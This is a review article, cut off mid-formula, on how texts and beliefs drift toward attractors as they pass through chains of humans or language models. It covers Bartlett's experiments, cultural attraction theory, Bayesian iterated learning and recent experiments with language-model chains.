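# Drift toward attractors in transmission chains of language models

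## What a transmission chain is and what counts as an attractor

A transmission chain is a sequence of agents in which each receives only the previous agent's output and uses it to produce the next message, as in the children's game of telephone. Psychologists have run chains with human participants for about a century, mostly with stories and drawings, and in the last few years researchers have begun to use language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce more of it) instead. Each step, in which an agent reads one message and writes the next, is called a hop. Drift is any change in the text along the way. Sometimes texts that began very differently drift toward the same wording, tone or claim, which is called an attractor. This now matters in practice because groups of AI agents also work by passing text to one another, and a tendency too weak to notice in one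 agent might grow over many hops.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase their own paraphrases over and over. One chain began with a human-written sentence about the filibuster, the procedure by which a minority in the United States Senate can hold up a vote. The model GPT-4o-mini did the rewriting. Here are the original (hop 0) and three later versions, broken into phrases:

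| Hop | Opening | What the filibuster does | Whom it restrains | From doing what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | This way | serves as a balance | 51 senators | steamrolling the opposition |
| 7 | In this way | serves as a safeguard | a majority of 51 senators | dominating the minority |
| 8 | In this manner | acts as a protection | a simple majority of 51 senators | overpowering the minority |
| 9 | In this way | serves as a safeguard | a simple majority of 51 senators | dominating the minority |

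By hop 7 the steamroller is gone and the sentence sounds like a civics textbook. Hop 8 then changes almost every phrase, and hop 9 changes them back, keeping only the word "simple". The model still rewrites the sentence at each hop, but it has started to alternate between two versions. Someone who saw only hop 7 or only hop 8 would find it an acceptable paraphrase.

### Bartlett's serial reproduction

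The design comes from the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who used it in his 1917 dissertation and made it famous in his book *Remembering* (1932). According to Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, Bartlett got the idea on a walk with Norbert Wiener, the inventor of cybernetics. One participant read a story twice at ordinary speed, waited about 15 minutes, and wrote it out from memory. The next participant read that version instead of the original, waited 15 to 30 minutes, and wrote out a new version for the next person to read. Bartlett called this serial reproduction and used it to study how a rumour, a story or a decorative design takes on the conventional form of the group that passes it around. In *Experiments on Remembering*, the part of the book that introduces the method, he describes that final form as the work of many successive people, whose combined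 changes he could study with the chain.

His best-known material was "War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale in which a young man joins a war party, learns that his companions are ghosts, and dies at sunrise the next day as "something black" comes out of his mouth. Wagoner reprints one chain of retellings of that ending, in which each participant made a small and rather sensible repair to the previous version. The first participant turned the phrase into a black thing that rushed out. In the third version it flew, and in the fourth it had become the man's soul, which "fled black from his mouth". Later the blackness dropped out, the soul became a spirit, and the spirit left this world. In the last version the man simply died.

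Drawings changed in a similar way. An Egyptian hieroglyph of an owl, copied from memory by one person after another, ended up as a black cat. The third participant reversed and doubled the curve of the wing, which suggested a tail, and later participants moved the tail to where a cat's would be and added whiskers. The beak mark became a ribbon with a bow. Across many texts, Bartlett found that proper names and titles tended to disappear. Stories gained a moral and explanatory links, while argumentative passages lost their explanatory links and shrank to a bare statement of conventional opinion. Chains of Indian participants also changed stories differently from chains of English participants, and elaborated more.

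Transmission chains are useful because small regular changes add up faster than random ones. Suppose that each hop makes a text one point more positive on some scale and adds a random error of about five points in either direction. After one hop, the error is much larger than the shift. After 25 hops, the shift is 25 points and the random error is also about 25, because independent errors partly cancel and so grow only with the square root of the number of hops. The bias is now as large as the noise, and averaging over several chains will show it clearly. (This assumes that every hop shifts the text by the same amount, which real chains need not do.) Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, list several biases that psychologists have found with written stories in chains: people favour negative over positive information, social over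 nonsocial information, and details that fit a stereotype over details that contradict it. Such a preference may barely show in the early hops. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes a chain experiment on gender stereotypes in which the first two participants still reproduced the details that contradicted them.

Some of what Bartlett saw came from his procedure, as he admitted. Ost and Costall (2002) point out in *Misremembering Bartlett* that he thought the experimental conditions strongly favoured abbreviation, and that writing out a story one has read is very different from telling it to listeners. His view of memory was also less dramatic than his reputation suggests. According to his theory, material that fits what people already expect should survive largely intact, and he held that the final product of a chain approaches stability. Later work supports the point that retelling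 preserves some things. In *Emotional Valence of Narratives Is Preserved Across Multiple Retellings*, Breithaupt, Li and Kruschke collected 19,086 retellings from 12,840 people and found that stories kept their emotional tone.

Bartlett's participants had to remember the story, and forgetting caused much of the change. A language model in a paraphrasing chain is given the whole previous text and changes it because its instructions tell it to write a new version, so the interesting question is which version it tends to write. Still, Derex and colleagues note that language models summarizing the same stories show many of the same preferences as human chains.

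### Why altered stories can stay the same

Folktales stay recognizable for generations, which is surprising if nearly every retelling alters them. One explanation is that people mostly copy faithfully and choose among the versions they have heard, so popular variants spread and the others die out. The anthropologist Dan Sperber proposed another in 1996, now called cultural attraction theory. According to *Cultural Attractors* (Claidière and Sperber, 2024), its central claim is that a tale can be stable in the population even if people transform it every time they pass it on, provided that their transformations tend toward the same form. Each teller's version differs from the one before, but the versions cluster around a canonical form.

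Suppose some versions of a tale are easier to remember than others. On the selection account, a teller who has heard several versions picks the memorable one and copies it. On the attraction account, a teller who has heard a less memorable version changes it into a more memorable one. Both could well be true of the same tale, and as Claidière and Sperber say, researchers now broadly agree that both processes can play a part in culture. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes.

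Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, traces the disagreement to different views of transmission. In a "preservative" account, the receiver copies what it is given, and any changes are errors. In a "transformative" account, the receiver reconstructs the original from what it was given and what it already knows, so change is part of the process. A language model told to paraphrase fits the transformative account well because it composes a new sentence and has not been told to keep the old words.

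Selection and transformation can push a population toward different values. Buskell illustrates this with Claidière and Sperber's model of smoking habits, in which each person smokes between zero and thirty cigarettes a day. Each new generation picks people from the previous one to learn from, but learns imperfectly, with one bias toward five cigarettes and another toward twenty-five. If people pick whom to imitate at random, the population ends up clustered around five and twenty-five. If they strongly prefer to imitate those who smoke ten, it clusters around ten, even though nobody's learning is biased toward that number. A team of AI agents in which one agent chooses among several drafts combines both processes, so its output may not settle on what the individual writers tend to produce. Even the filibuster chain included a selection step, since Wang and colleagues generated ten candidate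 paraphrases at each hop and passed on the most probable.

Buskell also found that researchers had been using "attractor" in four senses: a patterned tendency in how individuals transform things, a point around which variants cluster, a variant that becomes more common, and an equilibrium at which the population settles. In the smoking model, these senses do not coincide. For language models, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) uses the last sense, the point to which repeated rewriting would eventually converge. In all four senses, the word describes a pattern but does not explain it. Sperber, whom Buskell quotes, insisted that an attractor "does not physically 'attract' anything". The explanation has to come from whatever biases the individual steps. For human culture, that might be memory, colour vision or, for dry stone walls, gravity. For a language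 model, the obvious candidates are its training and the instruction it receives at each step.

### Four changes that are easy to confuse

Random copying error is the simplest way for a chain to change. Derex and colleagues describe a model of people copying stone handaxes, each trying to match the size of the last one. Human eyes cannot detect size differences below about 3%, so each copy comes out slightly too large or too small, with no bias toward either. Across many chains, the average size should stay the same while the spread grows, because the axes happen to get larger in some chains and smaller in others. When participants resized images of handaxes in a laboratory, the spread grew as the model predicted. Any single chain from that experiment might look like a trend toward bigger axes.

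Loss of detail can also be mistaken for other kinds of change. *Bartlett revisited* compares one person recalling a word list repeatedly with a chain of people passing the list along. Down the chain, people recalled fewer and fewer of the original words, but they falsely recalled related words at a steady rate. The share of false words therefore rose with every hop, and anyone who tracked only that share would wrongly conclude that people were inventing more. If enough detail is lost, texts also come to resemble one another because they have less content left that could differ.

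Steady movement in one direction is a bias, but it does not show that texts are moving toward a particular point. If two texts score 10 and 70 for positivity on a 100-point scale and each hop adds two points, they will score 30 and 90 after ten hops. Both have become more positive, but they are still 60 points apart.

Now suppose that each hop instead closes a fifth of the distance to 50. After ten hops, the low text has risen to about 46 and the high one has fallen to about 52, so little of their original difference is left. This is convergence from different starts, the only one of the four that shows an attractor. The attractor's position is 50. Its strength is the share of the starting difference that the chain removes, from 0 to 1, and here it is about 0.9 after ten hops. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* recounts experiments with human chains,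 where people learned a mathematical relationship from the previous person's answers. Whatever relationship the first person saw, the chains moved toward a few preferred ones, such as a straight line sloping upward.

By this standard, the retellings of "something black" show only movement toward the familiar, because a single chain does not show where other starting texts would have led. The best test starts some chains above the suspected attractor and some below it, which is impossible if the attractor is at the end of the scale. Texts that grow steadily more polite will all be equally polite once they reach the maximum, and after that steady movement looks the same as attraction.

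Three terms from the mathematics of repeated processes describe where chains end up. A fixed point is a text that a hop returns unchanged. It need not be an attractor. If a model repeats every input exactly, every text is a fixed point and none is an attractor. A cycle is a series of texts that recur in the same order. The two filibuster sentences nearly form a cycle of length two. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a chain ends up at the same attractor. The smoking model without selective imitation has two attractors and so two basins, roughly the lighter smokers and the heavier ones. When a chain has several basins, a small difference between starting points can change the outcome near a border between basins, but away from the borders even a large difference may disappear.

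Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a chain can settle into a region without ever repeating a sentence exactly, which makes attractors harder to recognize. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024) ran a chain of 50 agents that rewrote a story, and the versions stayed similar from the 14th generation to the 41st. They suggest that this may indicate an attractor but call the result preliminary. That caution is right, because they observed this in a single chain, which eventually moved away from those versions.

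### Frozen models and teams of agents

In all the language-model chains above, the models are frozen, meaning their parameters do not change, and only text passes from one hop to the next. In a different line of research, researchers train each new model on the previous model's output. These models sometimes shift toward their most likely outputs and lose the rarer ones, which is called model collapse. Evidence about one kind of chain does not apply directly to the other.

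Frozen chains matter because people now build systems in which language models work on each other's output. For example, a planner agent breaks a job into parts, worker agents carry them out, a reviewer comments on their drafts, and a summarizer condenses everything for whoever acts next. All of these agents may be copies of one model with the same tendencies. Yet most evaluations give a model one prompt written by a human and score one output. Perez, Kovač and colleagues argue that such tests could miss biases that are negligible in a single output but accumulate over many. In their own chains, the later texts often differed measurably from those after the first hop.

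A real team of agents may not closely resemble a chain. Critics of the human experiments have long objected that a straight line of participants is unrealistic, since people usually learn from several others. Derex and colleagues grant the point and defend the design as a deliberate simplification, but they also cite an experiment in which people who learned once from each of two demonstrators passed things on better than people who learned twice from the same one. AI agents often have a second source that a strict chain lacks, such as the original request, a shared file or another agent's separate report.

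## When theory predicts that a chain will amplify a weak bias

Suppose a language model leans 60 to 40 toward one of two answers whenever the text it has read leaves the question open, and copies of the model pass the question down a long chain. At the end of the chain, the favoured answer might appear 60% of the time, almost always, or only half the time, even though every copy has the same leaning. The outcome depends on how each copy turns its beliefs into an answer and how much evidence it gets from the previous copy.

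The mathematics comes from research on how languages evolve. Children learn a language from people who learned it themselves, so every language has passed through a long chain of learners, and some linguists suspect that this explains part of what all languages have in common. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out what happens in such a chain if every learner follows Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

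### One learner at a time

Take a button that controls a lamp. Pressing it either turns the lamp on (the on rule) or turns it off (the off rule), and each learner has to work out which. A learner goes through four steps:

1. It reads two records from the previous learner. Each gives the state of the lamp after one press, and each is wrong with probability 0.1.
2. It combines the records with its prior, which is 0.6 for the on rule and 0.4 for the off rule. For each rule, it multiplies the prior by the probability that this rule would have produced these records, then rescales the two results so that they add up to 1. The results are the posterior probabilities.
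3. It picks a rule.
4. It writes two new records that follow this rule, again with a 0.1 chance of error in each, and hands them to the next learner.

Nobody in the chain ever presses the button. A learner has only its prior and the two records, which can come out in three ways:

| Records | Probability if the previous learner held the on rule | Probability if it held the off rule | Posterior for the on rule |
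|---|---|---|---|
| Both "on" | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| One of each | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Both "off" | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.02 |

When the records disagree, they cancel out and the learner is back at its prior. Most of what follows depends on those cases.

### Learners who sample

Step 3 doesn't specify how the learner picks a rule. The learner might pick each rule with its posterior probability, so that a learner who is 60% sure of the on rule picks it 60% of the time. Griffiths and Kalish call this sampling from the posterior, and note that people often do something like it in experiments.

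In the button example, a sampler whose predecessor held the on rule switches to the off rule with probability 0.088, and the reverse switch has probability 0.133. If 600 of 1,000 such chains hold the on rule, about 53 of them switch away at the next hop and about 53 of the other 400 switch to it, so the split stays at 60 to 40. Any other split moves toward this one, because more chains switch in one direction than in the other. After ten hops, 63% of chains that began with the on rule hold that rule, as do 55% of chains that began with the off rule.

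The final split equals the prior, and Griffiths and Kalish proved that this holds in general. We can see why by imagining a huge collection of pairs, each consisting of a rule drawn from the prior and two records written according to that rule. If we replace every rule with a new one drawn from the posterior given its records, the overall proportions do not change, because the posterior is how often each rule lies behind those records. Replacing the records with new ones written from the rules also leaves the proportions unchanged. Statisticians alternate these two steps in Gibbs sampling, a method for drawing from distributions that they cannot easily compute. A chain of samplers alternates the same two steps, so in the long run each rule occurs in it as often as in the collection, and therefore as often as in the prior.

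Informally, the first records supply evidence only once, while the prior acts at every hop. Longer messages slow the drift but don't change where it ends.

A chain of samplers therefore reveals a bias without amplifying it. If the prior gives an option a probability of 0.6, the chain produces a 60% majority for that option. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses this to measure what language models expect before they see any data.

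### Learners who pick the most probable rule

A learner might instead always pick the rule with the higher posterior, which gives it the best chance of being right. When the two records disagree, it then picks the on rule every time rather than 60% of the time.

These maximizers switch from the on rule to the off rule only if both records are wrong, which happens with probability 0.01. They switch back if at least one record is wrong, which happens with probability 0.19. The flows balance when 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.01), or 95%, of the chains hold the on rule, even though its prior probability was only 60%.

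Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007), in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*, argued that this kind of amplification can turn a weak bias in learners into a strong regularity in human language. The size of the bias may hardly matter. In the button example, maximizers settle at 95% for any prior from just above 0.5 up to 81/82, about 0.988. Within that range the prior only breaks ties, so a prior of 0.51 has the same effect as one of 0.95. (Above it, learners pick the on rule even against two contrary records, and the off rule disappears.) According to *Simplicity and Specificity in Language*, the strength of a constraint in the mind may therefore be unrelated to how strongly it shows up across languages.

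If a weak innate bias produces nearly the same language as a strong one, natural selection hardly favours the strong one, and the genes behind it can drift. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* describes a simulation of this by Thompson and colleagues. In one starting population, everyone could learn only one type of language, and in the other nobody had any preference. Both populations evolved a very weak bias toward that type, and almost everyone in both spoke it.

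Maximizing does not always amplify a weak bias. If each learner sees one record instead of two, there are no ties, and a maximizer adopts the rule the record supports. The record is wrong 10% of the time whichever rule the previous learner held, so the flows between the rules balance at 50% and the chain shows no bias, even though every learner still has one. The table below repeats the calculation for longer messages.

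| Records per learner | Samplers settle at | Maximizers settle at | Share of the remaining distance maximizers cover per hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 60% | 95% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 60% | 93% | 5.6% |

The alternation between odd and even numbers is an artefact of the simple example. In general, a maximizer's weak bias affects the outcome only when the evidence leaves the choice open. Griffiths and Kalish show this with two languages that consist of a single word, "Gavagai!", which speakers call out when they see certain objects. Each learner observes one speaker and one object. If the two languages agree about that object, the observation cannot distinguish them, and a maximizer chooses the language its prior favours. By their formula, if the languages agree about half of all objects and speakers make errors 5% of the time, the favoured language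 ends up with about 95% of the chains, compared with 50% if the languages agree about nothing.

Noise also matters. With two records per learner and an error rate of *e*, a chain of maximizers with a weak prior settles at 1 − *e*/2 and covers a share 2*e* of the remaining distance at each hop. More accurate copying therefore strengthens the final bias but slows the approach to it. At an error rate of 1%, the chain settles at 99.5% but takes about 34 hops to get halfway there. An experiment with ten hops could easily miss the amplification.

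In *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017) review experiments with people and reach a similar conclusion. Weak biases can have strong effects as they accumulate over repeated transmission, but the opposite can also happen. Predicting amplification from a bias measured in a single learner also requires knowing how that learner chooses and how ambiguous its evidence usually is.

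### Ren and colleagues on language models

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied this theory to chains of language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. In their account, a model's prior comes from its training and the instruction in its prompt. The data are examples in the prompt that an earlier model wrote, and the hypothesis is whatever rule or style connects those examples.

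They claim that if all the models share a prior and each is a maximizer, meaning that it picks the most probable hypothesis, the chain ends up concentrated on a hypothesis at a peak of that prior. If a test between hops rules out some hypotheses, the chain goes to a peak among those that remain. They also claim that a language model continuing a list of examples behaves roughly like a maximizer, as if it first picked the most probable hypothesis and then wrote new examples from it.

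The prediction of amplification depends mostly on the claim that models maximize, which is doubtful. A model normally draws its words at random according to their predicted probabilities. If those probabilities average over several possible hypotheses, then by Griffiths and Kalish's analysis the chain behaves exactly like a chain of samplers and does not amplify the bias. Ren and colleagues assume that each model sees enough examples for one hypothesis to stand out, but in that case samplers and maximizers mostly pick the same hypothesis, and the prior has little effect on the choice. The claim about where chains end up is also too strong for short messages, since maximizers in the button example never stop switching, and with one or three records they do not even favour the on rule.

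Still, real chains may often be closer to maximizing than to sampling. Developers can lower a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, and Ren and colleagues found that chains converged faster at lower temperatures. Wang and colleagues' filibuster chain, which kept the most probable of ten paraphrases, was also closer to maximizing. Neither method is quite the same as choosing the most probable hypothesis, because a probable sentence can come from an improbable rule. Only experiments can show whether sampling or maximizing describes real chains better.

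In the main experiment, a model read examples that listed which objects were present and whether a light was on. It then wrote a rule that classified each of five objects as triggering the light, not triggering it, or undetermined, and used the rule to make up examples for the next generation. Over the generations, almost all of the model's probability shifted to one of the 243 possible rules.

The researchers planted a bias to test whether one could drive this. They renamed one object "screen" and added a sentence to the instructions about turning off the screen after the experiment. The sentence is irrelevant to the rule, but it makes the words "screen: off" more probable. The researchers tried six strengths of this bias. When the evidence was weak, five of the six chains became nearly certain that the screen did not trigger the light. Stronger evidence made the bias harder to amplify,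 as the theory predicts.

The researchers also tried to correct the chain by checking each new rule against the eight original examples. With an older version of GPT-3.5, the final rules explained an average of 4.8 of the eight examples without any check, and 7.7 when an external program pointed out errors. Yet the share of chains that ended with "screen: off" rose from 70% to 80%. In a newer version of the model it rose from 80% to 100%, and this check did not lower it in any of the four models. The check could catch only errors that the examples contradicted, and it missed the planted bias because the researchers had chosen examples that fitted "screen: off" as well as the alternative. A reviewer who compares every draft with its source would likewise miss a slant that the source does not contradict.

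In another experiment, a model read 20 invented acronyms with their expansions and wrote 20 more, which became the examples for the next round. Language models favour common words, so acronyms that spell one should spread. When between 4 and 10 of the original 20 spelled a common word, the share that did rose to between 93% and 98%. When only 2 did, it reached 44% on average. The chains moved strongly toward common words, but they all started at 50% or below and most finished near 100%, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chain that started above the final level would come back down to it.

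### Forgetting the message on the way to an attractor

Other theoretical work seems to predict the opposite of amplification. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) study when a team of agents beats a single agent on the same budget. Their Proposition 8 covers a yes-or-no answer passed down a chain of agents who add no new evidence. They measure the signal on a scale where 1 means the answer is always right and 0 means it is right half the time. If each hop flips the answer with probability *f*, each hop multiplies the signal by 1 − 2*f*. An answer that starts out right 90% of the time has a signal of 0.8. If each hop has a 5% chance of flipping it, the answer is right 64% of the time after ten hops, and its accuracy approaches 50% as the chain gets longer.

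One theory predicts that the chain will become nearly unanimous, and the other predicts that it will fade to noise. The button chains show that these predictions are compatible. Whether maximizers get one record or two, each hop keeps exactly 80% of the difference between chains that started with the on rule and chains that started with the off rule, so about 11% is left after ten hops. But the chains drift to 50% with one record and to 95% with two.

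The rate of signal loss determines how quickly a chain's output stops depending on its input, and the balance of errors determines where the output drifts. In Liu and colleagues' model, flips are equally likely in both directions, so the chain ends with both answers equally likely. If errors in one direction are more common, the same loss of signal moves the chain toward the answer they favour.

Accuracy is therefore also a poor measure of how much of the message has survived. Suppose that the button turns the lamp on, but the first learner thinks it turns the lamp off. With two records per learner, the chain becomes more accurate with every hop and ends up right 95% of the time. If the button actually turns the lamp off, the same chain ends up right 5% of the time. In both cases, the late learners know almost nothing about the original records. Chazelle and Wang (2016) write in *Self-Sustaining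 Iterated Learning* that the learners in such chains eventually "will be taught nothing they don't already know". They prove that a slight, steady increase in the length of the lessons can prevent this, whereas a relay that summarizes at every hop shortens the lessons.

### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption that no evidence enters from outside is probably the easiest to break. If the real button turns the lamp off and every learner in the two-record chain presses it once, with the same 10% chance of misreading the lamp, maximizers with the same 0.6 prior hold the on rule 14% of the time instead of 95%. One new observation per hop is enough to overturn the attractor, partly because it also breaks the ties. Liu and colleagues recommend chains only where the intermediate steps add something new, such as retrieved documents, tool results or verification. But the "screen: off" chains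 showed that the new evidence has to bear on the point where the bias operates.

The learners also need not share a prior. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* describes a result by Navarro and colleagues that in mixed chains the agents with stronger biases tend to prevail, or "extremists win". The button example shows the same effect. Suppose half the learners, in random order, are so committed to the on rule that no pair of records can make them switch, while the other half mildly favour the off rule. Then 84% of the chains end up with the on rule, because the committed learners influence the others but are not influenced by them.

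A chain that mixes different language models may still behave like a chain of one model if the models share a tendency. When Ren and colleagues mixed GPT-3.5 with Claude 3, the bias still grew. However, copies of one model may not share a prior, because Ren and colleagues define the prior to include the instruction, and each role in a team of agents may have a different instruction.

It is less clear whether a language model has a prior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* acknowledges that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. For Griffiths and Kalish, a prior is everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, not necessarily a stored list of probabilities, and their theory applies as long as the learner's behaviour is close enough to Bayes' rule. Amplification does not seem to require even approximately Bayesian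 behaviour. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with 300 generations of ten simple neural networks each. The networks learned quantifiers like "at least three", which stay true when more things are added, slightly more easily than others, and these quantifiers came to dominate from random starting points.

A paraphrasing chain is harder to fit into the theory, because a model that rewords a story has no hidden rule to infer. Perez and colleagues therefore distinguish their telephone games from Bayesian iterated learning, which predicts how a hypothesis will change. In their games, they track a property of the text itself, such as its tone.

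Part of the theory applies even without priors or hypotheses. If a frozen model receives the same instruction at every hop and reads only the previous text, the texts form a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. If every text can eventually lead to every other, and the chain is not locked into a fixed cycle, it has a single long-run distribution that does not depend on the starting text. With the randomness turned off, the chain can instead get stuck in a fixed point or cycle that depends on the starting text. Even with randomness, a chain may stay near one group of texts for longer than anyone runs it. Without a prior, a researcher also cannot predict where the chain will end up from the model's initial leaning. That depends on how often the model moves from each kind of text to each other kind, which a researcher can estimate only by starting the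 model from many different texts.

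## Experiments on repeated estimation, language learning and paraphrasing

The simplest chains repeat one narrow task, such as predicting how long a man will live or rewording a sentence. Because each answer is a number or a short text, researchers can run hundreds of chains and see exactly where they end. They can also work out where a chain would end if a very simple rule replaced the model, and sometimes the result is the same.

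### Predicting lifespans

Zhu and Griffiths, in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used chains to find out what GPT-4 expects before it sees any evidence. In one task, a program told GPT-4 the age of a random man and asked what age he would reach. The program then picked the next man's age at random between 1 and that prediction, and asked again. For each task, the researchers ran 100 chains of 12 predictions at a temperature of 1.

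GPT-4 only makes the predictions here, and the program generates the data for the next hop, which a learner would normally do as well. The age is random because one could meet a man at any point in his life. If GPT-4 samples its answers from its posterior, Griffiths and Kalish's proof implies that predictions late in the chain are samples from its prior.

The researchers estimated that chains about lifespans settled by the second prediction, while chains about film earnings took eleven predictions. For all six everyday quantities they tried, including the length of poems and the baking time of cakes, the most common final answers matched those of human chains. The full distributions sometimes differed, most clearly for the reigns of pharaohs. People overestimate these reigns because they assume modern lifespans, and GPT-4 was closer to the truth. The comparisons are rough because the researchers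 had only published figures of the human results and compared them by eye.

Another task was about cause and effect. GPT-4 read how often a gene was active in 16 DNA fragments without a certain protein and in 16 with it, and then estimated the strength of the protein's effect and of the background causes. These chains started from four combinations of weak and strong causes and settled after seven or eight hops. Zhu and Griffiths then asked GPT-4 for new judgments and tried to predict them with a Bayesian model. The prior from the chains did little better than a prior that treated all strengths as equally likely. When the protein activated the gene, the predictions had a correlation with GPT-4's answers of 0.86 using the prior from the chains and 0.85 using the other prior. When the protein blocked the gene, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the typical error was slightly larger with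 the prior from the chains.

GPT-4 also predicted when superhuman AI would arrive, given a year in which human-level AI arrives. The program then drew the year for the next round at random between 2024 and that prediction. The median final prediction was 2042. This is weak evidence of a belief about 2042 in particular, because a model that just added ten years to every date would end up with a median of about 2043 in the same procedure.

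An earlier paper, *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022), used chains to study the expectations of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. At each step, a program blanked out one randomly chosen word of a sentence and BERT replaced it. "Food was running short" became "time was running short" and then "time was running out". After enough steps, the sentences no longer depended on the starting sentence, but they still varied greatly. In a sample of 5,000 sentences, the ranking of words by frequency was close to that in BERT's training text (a correlation of 0.75), although BERT produced somewhat too many nouns and too few verbs.

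The BERT chains could also get stuck. Once a sentence contained "Papua New Guinea", BERT was unlikely to change any one of the three words while the other two remained. Some chains kept the same sentence for thousands of rounds, so Yamakoshi and colleagues occasionally restarted them from a fully blank sentence.

### Coin flips and false priors

In the coin task, GPT-4 was given the outcome of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100. The program then simulated ten flips of a coin with the predicted bias for the next hop. Over 12 hops, the predictions moved toward 0 and 100, as they had in human chains. If this result reflects GPT-4's prior, the prior is strange, because it favors coins that almost always land on the same side.

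Cui and Yu (2025) offer a simpler explanation in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*. Suppose a model has no prior about coins and just repeats the proportion of heads in its input. After 3 heads in 10 flips, it predicts 30 in 100. The program then simulates ten flips of a coin that lands heads 30% of the time and perhaps gets 4 heads, so the model now predicts 40. The predictions move up and down at random until all ten flips in a round come out the same. The model then predicts 0 or 100, so every later flip has the same result and the prediction never changes again.

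The drift comes from random copying error, and a chain that reaches either end of the scale stays there. On average, each hop removes a tenth of the coin's remaining unpredictability (the chance that two flips differ), so about 70% is gone after 12 hops. The predictions pile up at 0 and 100 even though the model has no bias toward either. Cui and Yu call the result a "false prior".

The starting point can expose it. Chains of samplers forget where they started. A chain that repeats proportions ends at all heads 30% of the time if it starts with 3 heads in 10, and 70% of the time if it starts with 7. Zhu and Griffiths had started their chains at 30%, 50% and 70% heads, so their combined results would probably have looked symmetrical in either case. Cui and Yu repeated the task from many starting values, again at a temperature of 1:

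| Model | Where its coin chains ended |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | All heads or all tails, in proportions set by the starting value |
| GPT-4o | All heads |
| Gemma 2 2B | Mostly all tails |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | Spread around half heads |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly few heads, whatever the start |

GPT-4o-mini behaved almost exactly like the model that repeats proportions. Temperature makes a model's answers vary only if the model assigns a reasonable probability to several answers, and GPT-4o-mini apparently assigned nearly all the probability to one.

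A small quirk in a model's predictions can determine where its chains end. Cui and Yu found that GPT-4o avoids predicting zero heads, even after ten tails. Its chains therefore can't get stuck at 0% heads, and all of them eventually reach 100% and stay there. This can happen even if GPT-4o doesn't favour heads in any ordinary case, so someone who tested it on five or six heads out of ten could find nothing wrong and would not foresee this outcome.

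Cui and Yu did not test GPT-4 itself, so they show only that its coin result need not reflect a prior. A model fails their test if its end state depends on the start, which shows that it is not sampling from a posterior, but a deterministic model can also pass. All six models passed on life expectancy, and Cui and Yu conclude that they were answering stochastically there. But a model that always answered 80 for any man under 75 would also pass, because the program draws a new age at every hop. They reply that a deterministic process with a stable end state usually reflects some prior. This seems right, since the answer 80 does reflect an expectation about lifespans, but the spread of the final answers could then come largely from the program's random draws.

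### What an invented language loses

In the next experiment, from *Searching for Structure* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef, 2024), the models produced everything they passed on. Copies of Llama 3 70B learned invented words for 27 items, each a group of one, two or three identical shapes. There were three possible shapes and three possible colours. The words started as random strings of syllables such as "watopo".

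The experiment had six chains of eight generations, with two copies of the model in each generation. The copies read the words for 15 items and wrote them out again. Then they played a game in which one copy named an item and the other had to pick it out from among four others. Finally, they wrote words for all 27 items, including the 12 they had not seen. The next generation learned some of these words.

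The words became easier for the model to learn. In the first generation, it reproduced only 45% of the words correctly, although they were all in its prompt. After one generation of use, it made far fewer mistakes. The words also came to share more letter sequences. The proportion of distinct letter sequences in a vocabulary fell from 0.158 to 0.071 over the eight generations.

But the language also lost distinctions. The share of unique words fell from 71% to 52%, or from about 19 different words for the 27 items to about 14. One language that the models developed before any transmission between generations shows how this happens. Its words began with the shape and ended with the number, such as "pepi" for two or "pitite" for three. The word "ginupitite" stood for three of the second shape, whether they were orange, green or blue. The system is regular, but a listener often cannot tell the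 colour from the word.

The words also grew longer, whereas in human experiments they usually get shorter. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that this is because the model does not have to memorize them. Communication between the copies did not improve in later generations. They picked the right item about 70% of the time from the first round on, while the researchers put the rate for guessing at 25%.

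The researchers conclude that transmission amplified weak biases in the model. This is plausible, but most of the gain in learnability came after one generation, so the gain is weak evidence of what long chains add. Another measure, how consistently similar items had similar words, rose too little over the generations to rule out chance. This is surprising because the researchers passed on only the vocabulary of whichever copy scored higher on that measure. All the chains also started with random words, so nobody knows whether a perfectly regular language would have stayed regular or lost its colour words too.

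Some of the repetition may come from the model always picking the most probable continuation. The researchers suspect that once a word had appeared twice in the prompt, the model became more likely to use it again. An accidental duplicate could then spread through the vocabulary.

### Paraphrases that alternate

Wang and colleagues put 1,000 English sentences through 15 rounds of paraphrasing with each of eight models. One was the filibuster sentence from the first section, which ended up alternating between two versions. They found the same alternation in all eight models, to different degrees. Each text resembled the one two rounds earlier more than the one just before it.

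They measure this with a periodicity score. The edit distance *d* between two texts is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If *T*ᵢ is the text after round *i*, the score is

τ = 1 − the average of *d*(*T*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ₋₂) over rounds 3 to 15.

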